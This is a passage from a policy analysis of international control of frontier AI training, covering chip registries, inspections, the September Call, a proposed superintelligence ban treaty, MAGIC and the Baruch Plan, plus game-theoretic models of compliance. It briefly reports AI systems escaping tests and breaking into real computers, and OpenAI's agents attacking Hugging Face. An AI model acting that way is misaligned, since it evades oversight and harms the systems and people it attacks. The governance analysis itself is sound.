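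The tests are a weak basis for ordering a pause. Small changes in how testers phrase their questions can alter the results, and the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Researchers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify intervention, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe, but admit that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The institutes would rarely order a pause if they needed proof of danger, and could hardly approve anything if they needed proof of safety. The treaty does not specify what happens when two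 institutes disagree.

| | Belfield's agency | Trager's organisation | Scholefield's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Member states, and companies through national law | States seeking certification, and companies through national licences | Member states, and civilian and military developers |
| What they report | Planned runs, risk assessments, chip transfers | How the national regulator meets the standards | Customers' compute use, chip sales, audit results |
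| Who enters a data centre | National inspectors, later the agency's own | National inspectors | National institutes and private auditors, perhaps also international inspectors |
| Who decides on a breach | The agency assesses compliance, and exporters act on it | The organisation | The institutes judge a model's risk, and states enforce the rules |
| What follows | Exporters withhold advanced chips | Certified states restrict trade in AI products | The government pauses the run |

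### One declared run, from notice to finding

Suppose that a company in a member state plans to train a model on 32,500 H100s for 90 days, which comes to 10²⁶ FLOP. With provisions from all three designs, and the verification methods described earlier, the run could go like this:

1. **Notice.** Two months ahead, the company gives its national regulator the site, the dates, the number of chips and the planned compute, together with a risk assessment and a security plan. The regulator reviews them and sends the inspectorate a summary without trade secrets.
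2. **Chip count.** The inspectorate looks up the site in the chip registry. If the registry places 36,000 chips there, the company has to explain the other 3,500.
3. **Visit.** Inspectors pick 59 of the site's roughly 4,060 servers at random and examine the seals and monitoring devices. If someone has tampered with 5% of the servers, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
4. **Tests.** About every 22 days, when the company has used another quarter of the planned compute, the national institute tests the latest version of the model.
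5. **Final account.** The company reports its total, and the inspectorate compares it with power records and repeats a few randomly chosen steps of the training.

Now suppose the power records show that the chips kept working for 36 days after the declared end. At the same rate, they could have performed another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company says the chips were answering customers' questions, and its logs confirm this for 30 days. The remaining six days leave up to 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained.

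Whether this is a breach depends on the rule. Six days of computing is far below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but well above 10²⁴. If the company spent those days training the same model further, the compute also belongs in its cumulative total, and its report was wrong. Inspectors may be unable to tell whether it did without seeing files that the company refuses to show. The company's government would point out that the gap is only 7% of the run, well within the European Commission's 30% margin. A careful inspectorate would probably say that it could not confirm the declaration and ask for more records.

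The penalties in the first two designs are too severe for such a finding. Exporters would have to cut off a whole country's chip supply, or its trading partners would have to restrict its AI products, because of six days at one company. They would probably wait, and meanwhile the company would have a finished model. An inspectorate would also need smaller measures, such as extra visits or a hold on that company's chip orders. A pause during the run would be better timed, but step 4 leads to a pause only if the tests reveal a danger and the government acts against its own company.

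A hidden run would never enter this process, so Scholefield and colleagues would allow challenge inspections, in which one state requests a short-notice visit to a site it suspects. They think an international institution should perhaps carry out inspections, because visits by a rival's officials would create more suspicion. The state requesting a visit would still need evidence, such as a satellite image or an informant's report, and might not want to reveal its source.

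### Votes, money and staff

*International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and majority voting among the open questions for any new AI body. Under consensus, an accused state can block the finding against it. With one vote per country and a simple majority, states that train no frontier models could outvote the United States and China together, and neither would be likely to join on those terms. A compromise is to require a majority both among all members and among the countries with the largest training sites. But if the second group has only two countries, each has a veto, because a majority of two requires both votes.

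It may work better to let the staff's findings stand unless a large majority of members rejects them. The EU has a similar rule for changes to its compute threshold. Such a rule would protect the inspectorate from a single offended member, but states would have to give up more control at the start, when they trust the inspectorate least.

The threshold will need frequent review. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, while Heim and Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months. Diplomats rarely agree on changes that quickly, which is a good reason to let technical staff set the threshold within limits that the members choose.

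The number of inspectors the agency needs depends on how many sites it visits. If four inspectors spend a week at each site twice a year, and each inspector works 40 weeks a year, the agency would need 28 inspectors for the roughly 140 data centres that had more than 100 megawatts in 2023. It would need 265 for the upper estimate of 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts. At an assumed $300,000 per inspector, including travel, the annual cost would be about $8 million or $80 million, before laboratories and equipment. A very low training-compute threshold would make any such plan impossible. Miotti and Wasil once suggested 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in 29 days.

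Member states could fund the inspectorate through assessed contributions, but then the largest contributor could threaten to withhold its share. A fee on training runs would avoid that. Belfield counted five to ten companies able to carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year, so there might be 5 to 20 runs annually. If each costs $140 million, a 1% fee would raise $7 million to $28 million, which could pay for the smaller team but not the larger one. The fee would also give the inspectorate a financial interest in approving runs. Fixed contributions from the companies, whether or not they train anything that year, would remove that interest.

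Good inspectors would be hard to hire, because the engineers who can spot a disguised training run can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting. Scholefield and colleagues review work by Wasil and others, who suggest that a joint research programme could attract technical staff to the oversight body. Member states would also want to veto individual inspectors, and a state that did so often could leave the agency with nobody who understood that state's data centres.

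### Trade secrets and espionage

Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. AI companies have more to lose from a single visit, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a trillion-parameter model. Even without touching a computer, an experienced engineer could learn a good deal from the layout of a cluster's network and cooling.

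Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring functions. Hosts could also require visitors to bring no electronics and use only equipment that both sides have examined. Under these rules, inspectors would not need to see the model.

Spies can also get into AI companies without becoming inspectors. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. A foreign intelligence service that can already break in over the internet gains little from placing an agent among the inspectors. As companies improve their security, inspectors will account for a larger share of the remaining risk, so objections to them may grow.

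The inspectorate's files would also be a target, because they would show where the world's AI chips are, who uses them and how developers protect their models. The agency could keep only totals and hashes and leave the rest with national regulators, but its analysts would then have less data to compare when a figure looked wrong.

Testing the models is harder. Scholefield and colleagues report that Merlin Stein and colleagues would let private auditors run simple tests from outside, but would reserve tests with access to the weights for public staff with security clearances. No American agency will clear a Chinese official for that work. The more access a test requires, the more likely it is that only the developer's own government can run it, and the less it reassures a rival. An international inspectorate is therefore better suited to counting chips and checking workloads than to judging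 whether a model is dangerous.

### The September Call and its supporters

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the UN on 21 September 2026. The appeal, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The signatories ask companies for mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation, and ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that can set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*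 (2026).

The signatories cited recent cases of AI systems escaping from tests and breaking into real computers, and warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace control. They also wanted oversight that did not widen the gap between countries in access to AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal. He had said days earlier that the world could not afford a "race to the bottom on AI safety", as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports.

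The Call mentions neither chips nor training compute. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, so an institution built on them might convene only after the training run was over. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding, that it leaves the thresholds to later negotiations, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch.

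France soon issued its own appeal, President Macron's Paris Call of 9 November, which has the support of governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promise to disclose known risks and prepare ways to shut their models down, but that the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks enforcement power. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the meeting and wants to put AI high on the agenda of the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured closer technical exchanges but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

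### Singapore, China and the United States at the UN

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly in September that the UN should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one it has for climate change. He also suggested an institution for common technical standards, The Irish Times reports. A framework convention starts with general duties, and the parties add detailed protocols later. States could agree now that frontier training needs oversight and postpone decisions on the compute threshold and inspections, but they might never agree on the protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose advice Scholefield and colleagues summarise, would list the planned protocols in the convention, with deadlines for negotiating them.

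China did not sign the September Call, but it supports a role for the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework" and align their technical standards. He also attacked Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, as an exclusive circle that forces countries to pick sides. China has an interest in moving the discussion from a group of chip suppliers that excludes it to a forum where it has a veto. Consensus would also let it block any inspection rule it disliked, and its support for a UN framework does not mean it would admit inspectors.

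The United States rejected the idea outright. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump gave his reason after meeting President Xi: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The two presidents did agree on a hotline for dangerous incidents.

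Trump's argument makes sense if the main danger is that China catches up, because inspections would reveal something about American methods and a limit would hold back the leader more than those behind it. The argument is much weaker if the main danger is an accident. America's lead over China protected nobody when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Supporters of a global body also argue that neither a handful of companies nor two governments should control so powerful a technology alone. The Irish Times describes this as the view of much of the world.

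### What the UN already has

The UN has two new AI bodies, but neither can carry out inspections. Arab News' *AI joins list of global challenges on agenda for UN meeting* reports that the General Assembly decided in August 2025 to set up a global forum, where governments discuss AI policy, and an independent scientific panel. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Its mandate is limited to non-military uses of AI. It is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to publish a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, on the day of the September Call, and that Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel.

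The forum at least lets more countries take part. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) counted 118 countries that belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance. The panel could help prepare for an inspectorate by giving governments a shared account of the risks. *International AI Institutions* reports two doubts about this route: the UN's climate panel built on almost two decades of earlier international assessments, and researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need from companies. The AI panel has no power to demand a developer's training records or test results.

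### Who could start without Washington

Of the five places whose firms Belfield considers critical for chips, only the Netherlands signed the September Call at its launch. In November, the United States, Japan and South Korea instead joined seven other countries in a Pax Silica declaration on the security of AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both texts, so some governments evidently see no conflict between American leadership on supply and a UN role in oversight. Still, the Call's signatories could not run the Secure Chips Agreement alone. ASML's machines would give them some leverage over future chip factories, but none over chips that TSMC has already made.

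They would have a better chance with Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, which relies on access to markets. The EU already applies its rules to foreign developers who want European customers. Canada, Australia and others could recognise each other's regulators and set common conditions for the models they let in. The United States might respond with tariffs or slower chip licences. But however many countries joined, their inspectors would have no right to enter the American and Chinese data centres where most frontier training takes place.

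## Could an international body license, cap or run frontier training?

An inspectorate could report that a training run broke the rules, but governments would still decide whether to stop it. Some proposals would hand that decision to an international body. The mildest would let it approve or refuse each large run. Others would have it enforce a ban on all runs above a certain size, and a few would make it the only organisation allowed to train frontier models. No state has accepted any of these proposals. But in 1946 the United States offered to give an international authority a similar monopoly over atomic energy.

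### Approval before each run

A company that needs approval has to wait for an answer before it starts training, while one that only has to give notice can start on the date it named. Belfield compares the approval stage of his scheme to rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments, which regulators already approve in advance. *International AI Institutions* lists a plan from the campaign group PauseAI, under which an international agency would approve both training and the release of models.

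Waiting for approval would be expensive, because the 32,500 H100s in the example cost about $47 million a month at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, even if they stand idle. An agency could therefore hurt a company just by being slow, and a government with influence over the agency could delay a rival's run without voting against it. A deadline after which runs are approved automatically would limit this, but an overworked staff might then let through runs it had not examined.

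A model's abilities become clear only after training, so beforehand the agency could examine only the planned compute, methods, data, security and timing of tests.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed procedure for approving training runs, covering those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator shows international staff all its training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. If the model later shows worrying abilities, the staff can order a pause.

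No frontier developer would accept this today, because its code is too valuable to show to a rival's officials. Under the draft, the code would be less of a secret because nobody could train anything larger and everyone would use the same approved techniques.

### A ban led by the United States and China

The rest of the draft covers training runs that nobody may carry out. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the draft. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, could cause human extinction. They want to halt progress toward it until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

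**Purpose and definitions (Articles I and II).** Each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove intent.

**Who decides (Article III).** An Executive Council governs the agreement. At first, its only members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Other countries can join the agreement and may be invited to debates, but they have no vote.

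Article IV bans training that uses 10²⁴ FLOP or more, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit, and people could keep using them. The technical body could allow exceptions, such as for medical systems or self-driving cars.

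**Chips (Articles V to VII).** Within 120 days, each government has to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared site. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely. Governments update the chip register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they cannot monitor has to stop making chips. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner has to switch it off.

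Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as the limit for unregistered clusters because a cluster of that size, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At that speed, someone could download a published model and pass the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training after 73 days, without having to register the cluster. They mention that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100s, which would double the time to about five months.

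**Research (Articles VIII and IX).** The draft also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, help developers train outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Without these restrictions, better algorithms would make the compute threshold less effective, as described earlier. Progress can also be sudden. According to one estimate cited in the paper, the transformer architecture used in today's language models alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Tracking the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies would be manageable, but the wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the main AI conferences.

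The restriction on research is the hardest part to enforce. A few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm, as the authors acknowledge, and a government could hide such a group much more easily than a data centre. Democracies would also find it hard to ban the publication of mathematics. The authors agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep a compute limit effective for decades.

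**Inspection and force (Articles X to XII).** Any party can request a challenge inspection, and the host then has 24 hours to open the site. But the Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China can each block inspections on their own territory. The Council also cannot find either country in violation without that country's consent. The draft makes up for this by sending everything the technical body learns to both governments, which run their own intelligence operations and draw their own conclusions.

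A party with credible evidence of a forbidden project may take what the draft calls Protective Actions. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but it may go on to sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips, and launch military strikes on data centres. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Parties may also take these actions against countries that never signed. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", but many governments would deny that a training run is one.

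Smaller countries would thus come under a powerful common authority, but between the United States and China the agreement would depend mostly on each side's own intelligence gathering and willingness to act.

**Changes and withdrawal (Articles XIII to XV).** The technical body checks whether the limits are still low enough by testing permitted models, and only the Council can amend the text. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Small countries might comply under pressure, but China or the United States would hardly give up its chips to regain the freedom to use them. The paper suggests that each could install switches able to shut down the other's clusters, but the draft does not include them.

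### Higher caps and limits on speed

Two other plans from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, set the threshold for a ban a thousand times higher. The table uses figures collected by Koopmanschap and Barten, with processing speeds converted into the equivalent number of H100s running at peak 16-bit speed.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
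|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Approval or licence above | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ban on processing speeds above | No fixed limit | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,100 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (101,000 H100s) |
| Monitoring or licensing of hardware above | 16 H100s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (101 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,010 H100s) |
| Further training of existing models | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Licence for changes that add abilities | No separate limit |

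If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. The gap between the plans is about six years of research, which helps explain why the plan with the lowest cap restricts research so tightly.

A limit on a cluster's computing speed determines how quickly someone could cheat. If these limits apply to training, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues allow would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of its peak, while Aguirre's would need about 290 days. An inspector who found a permitted cluster doing forbidden work would therefore have much more time to act under the first limit.

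The plans also differ in how they would catch violators. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only the plan by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored sites. Miotti and colleagues rely more on licences, inspectors and checks on cloud customers. Aguirre relies on controls built into hardware and on cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Koopmanschap and Barten list no measures in his plan for finding hidden data centres, though this matters less with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP than with a low one.

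Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, made the political case for banning superintelligence in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to prohibit it at home and then build a coalition that would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to develop it. He points to supporters as politically far apart as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but concedes that Washington has little interest in international cooperation.

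### One project for the world, or for allies

Governments could also set up an organisation that trains frontier models itself. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one facility, run by the consortium, be allowed to train models above a compute threshold, and suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would make their cloud companies refuse larger runs and would withhold AI chips from countries outside the consortium.

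MAGIC would begin by building models about as capable as existing ones but easier to understand and control. It would build stronger models only after proving these safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for better ideas. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, its scientists would see only their own part of the work, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Members would share the useful results, such as new medicines.

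*Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a global compute cap and argues that the cap would let MAGIC's researchers work without a race. This holds only if members trust the cap. If they suspected a hidden project in another country, they would have the same reason to hurry as companies have now. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open whether a worldwide moratorium is politically possible and what rules would enforce it.

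People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but most plans under that name would not restrict anyone. *International AI Institutions* describes one from LAION, a group that promotes open AI research, for a publicly overseen laboratory with at least 100,000 AI chips, run by the United States and its allies. If it had 100,000 H100s, the laboratory could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month with less than 1% of the world's computing stock as of January 2026. It would help universities and smaller countries, but it would also add another frontier developer, and it would publish its work.

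Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot project, attract more money if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield favors a joint project partly because he expects that the largest training run of 2030 could need hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could pay. He also thinks it would be more legitimate and more secure than a project run by a company or a single state.

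Japan and the Netherlands would probably be better off with a share in the project than depending on American companies. China's rivals would pool their chips and money, and would approach China about an agreement only once they were further ahead. That might persuade China's leaders to negotiate, or to spend whatever it took to catch up.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when the UN set up a commission on atomic energy in January 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee to prepare the American position. Its advisers worked under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, shaped much of their report.

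The advisers did not believe that inspectors could police rival national programmes. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended. The advisers also doubted that good scientists would want a job that involved only watching others. Their proposed Atomic Development Authority would therefore control the world's uranium and thorium, operate the plants that turned them into bomb material, and carry out the research on explosives. Countries could do less dangerous work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. A government that built its own enrichment plant would be in breach, whatever its intentions. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its soil.

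The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN commission in June 1946. He added penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Under the plan, the authority would first survey and take control of raw materials. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

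Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and controls would follow. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. It expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the authority, which would have power over Soviet mines and factories and send foreigners into a closed country. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go further without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

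Historians still disagree about whether any offer could have succeeded. In 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may never have meant to stop it. The American terms gave him little reason to, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its programme while the United States still had bombs. Acheson had thought the fight over the veto pointless, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were.

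Scher and colleagues give both rivals a veto, which avoids an objection like the Soviet Union's but means the Council cannot rule against either of them.

### Whether a monopoly would be easier to check

The advisers' argument about ownership also applies to training. In the earlier example, an inspector could not tell whether six unexplained days of computing were a breach, because the company was allowed to train. If only one body may carry out large training runs, any large run elsewhere is a violation, whatever its purpose.

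But the AI proposals copy the monopoly without the ownership of materials that went with it in 1946. MAGIC would leave chips with cloud companies, which also use them to answer users' questions. Inspectors would still have to distinguish that work from training, and the methods for doing so are far from ready. An authority that owned all the large data centres would avoid this problem, but it would have to run services on which millions of people and businesses depend. Buying the world's stock of chips as of January 2026 would cost roughly $470 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, before buildings and power. Owning the known data centres also would not reveal hidden ones.

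### Power, theft and who gives up what

A body that controlled all frontier training would be dangerous if a government or a small group of officials took it over. *International AI Institutions* cites one critic, Howard, who argues that central control would also favour the AI companies that are already powerful, as well as criminals willing to steal models.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because if a company builds superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people will control it. This is a good argument for a ban, under which nobody would have such a system, but not for MAGIC, whose purpose is to build very capable models. Hausenloy and colleagues rely instead on broad membership and shared benefits, but they accept that security may limit the most sensitive research to a few participants.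 Most members would then receive benefits such as medicines but would have to trust the people running the models.

The MAGIC proposal also cites the wartime Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers at its peak, as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret. The project stayed secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945. A stolen frontier model would be more useful than those plans were, because it would work as soon as someone loaded it onto enough chips. Supporters can fairly answer that AI companies are poorly protected now, and that one well-guarded site may be safer than ten weak ones. They also suggest a network of up to ten laboratories as an alternative. Like the scattered plants of 1946, this would make a seizure by one host less decisive, but it would give spies more places to try.

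Rivals would also have to agree on the order in which they give things up, the problem that defeated Baruch. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement, but they argue that the lead is small. Their rough estimate from 2025 is that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. They also argue that the lead is worth nothing if the winner's own system kills everyone, which will convince only governments that share that fear. They propose starting with hotlines and exchanges of information, which require little of either side.

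Their draft does avoid Baruch's sequence, because both countries would stop large runs and register their chips at the same time. The United States would have more to shut down, but China would also give something up. The draft bans research on better AI chips and requires both Council members to consent to any transfer of chipmaking equipment, so Washington could keep China permanently behind in chip production. Chinese negotiators would probably want access to that equipment before they agreed to stop developing their own.

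## Can rivals limit training with no common authority?

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves, so in a dispute each would have to judge the evidence and choose a response alone. Two rivals could also agree on limits and leave each side to judge and respond this way without creating a council or an inspectorate, as Washington and Moscow did in their strategic arms treaties.

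### Why rivals sometimes hold back

Scholars of international relations call a world without a common authority "anarchy". In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis asked why states under anarchy often fail to restrain themselves even when all of them would gain. A state that arms for protection makes its neighbour less safe, so the neighbour arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. Jervis thought restraint more likely if mutual cooperation brings larger gains, a state loses less when the other cheats, cheating brings smaller gains, open rivalry does more harm, or each side has better reason to expect the other to cooperate.

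He added that restraint is hardest where attacking is easier than defending and where nobody can tell an offensive weapon from a defensive one. Training compute comes close to this case. The same chips can serve a chatbot or train a frontier model, and a government that expects the first developer of very capable AI to gain a lasting advantage will think it dangerous to wait. Tools for checking workloads would at least help with the second condition, because they could show a rival whether the chips are serving a chatbot or training a frontier model.

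Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can survive the decline of the dominant power that organised it, because agreed rules help governments even if nobody enforces them. The rules define what counts as a breach, make it easier to learn what other governments are doing, and put a government's reputation in other fields at risk if it cheats in one. They work best among governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time.

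### An example with invented payoffs

Suppose two countries have agreed not to carry out training runs above some limit. The payoffs below are invented and measure nothing real.

| | B keeps to the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaks the limit** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If neither rival can see what the other is doing, each does better by breaking the limit. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. Both therefore break the limit and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by keeping it.

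Now suppose that B catches a breach in time with probability *p* and responds by resuming its own training, which leaves A with 1. A's expected payoff from cheating is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5 − 4*p*

A gets a payoff of 3 by keeping to the limit, so it does at least as well by complying as by breaching when *p* is at least 0.5. Monitoring that catches half of all breaches in time would be enough, and neither side would need a court or a police force.

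If a secret breach is instead worth 20, the expected payoff from cheating is 20 − 19*p*, so restraint is at least as good as cheating only when *p* is at least 17/19, or about 0.9. In general, if a secret breach is worth *T*, *p* must be at least (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 1). At *T* = 100 that is 0.98, which is higher than any current verification method could guarantee.

Expectations about a decisive lead therefore matter at least as much as the quality of the monitoring, because a government's beliefs about the technology, right or wrong, determine how tempting a breach looks. Imperfect checks may be good enough if governments think a secret run would give them a few months' advantage in selling software, but almost no checks are if they think it would settle the contest for good. President Trump seemed to believe in a decisive lead when he signed an accord with AI companies in September 2026.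 "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, using his administration's name for AI in general, and he added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

A decisive lead also removes the long future in Keohane's argument, because a state that wins the contest outright has no later cooperation to lose. Suppose instead that the lead is not decisive, and that B always discovers a breach too late to stop it and then never cooperates again. If A values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, restraint is worthwhile when *d* is at least (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 1), the same fraction as before. At *T* = 5, a government that values next year half as much as this year will comply.

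False alarms can end an agreement that both sides are keeping. If an honest country had a 10% chance of being falsely accused each year, and any accusation ended the agreement, the agreement would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting five years. Governments therefore need milder responses than returning to open racing, such as delaying their next concession.

### Each side checks the other

In mutual verification, two governments inspect each other without a secretariat. Each would give the other a list of its large data centres and the chips in them. Each would send its own inspectors to the other's sites, with sensors that engineers from both countries had examined, and analyse the results at home. A government that suspected a breach would raise it with the other directly and, if the answer didn't satisfy it, decide for itself what to do.

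An agreement between two governments with no common authority avoids many of an inspectorate's problems. The governments have no votes to arrange and no shared budget that one of them could cut, and each relies on inspectors it chose. But they give up the neutral finding that an inspectorate could offer other countries.

The visits have to be frequent enough to catch a run before it ends. This calculation uses the 90-day run on 32,500 H100s and assumes, generously, that any visit to the site during the run would expose it. If visits come at random, on average once every *m* days, the chance of at least one in 90 days is 1 − e^(−90/*m*). A 50% chance requires a visit about every 130 days, and a 90% chance one about every 39 days. If the other government needs 30 days to agree on a response and carry it out, only visits in the first 60 days count, and a 90% chance requires one about every 26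 days. Permanent sensors could replace that many visits at much lower cost, but only if they worked.

Several weak checks can together make detection likely. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification had a 30% chance of exposing a breach, and the layers were independent, there would be an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) that at least one exposed it. That is well above the 50% needed when cheating is worth 5, but slightly below the level needed when it is worth 20. In practice, several layers would sometimes fail together, for instance at a small hidden site.

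The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as equal treatment. If the United States declared 100 sites and China declared 25, 20 visits a year each would let China inspect a fifth of the American sites and the United States four-fifths of the Chinese ones. Inspecting equal shares would require four times as many Chinese visits to American sites as American visits to Chinese sites, and Congress would probably object. The governments could weight visits by the number of chips at each site, but the country with more compute would still have to accept more visits.

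Some of the relevant chips are outside both the United States and China. A Chinese company may train in Malaysia, and an American one in the Gulf. Neither government can invite the other's inspectors into a data centre in a third country, so even an agreement between the two would need the consent of several host countries.

Rivals can reach a first agreement more easily if it commits them to little. They could promise not to exceed a certain size of training run for the next six months, and renew the promise if both are satisfied. The short term limits the gain from cheating and the harm to the other side. The agreement also gives both countries practice at checking compliance before they depend on it. The approach works only while six months is too short to gain a decisive lead, so the two governments would do better to start early.

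### The threat to disable a rival's project

Better monitoring and harsher penalties both make a breach less attractive. In the example, a country that gets caught receives 1, the payoff of an ordinary race. If it received −10 instead, restraint would be at least as good as a breach when *p* ≥ 17/30, or about 0.57, even if an undetected breach were worth 20.

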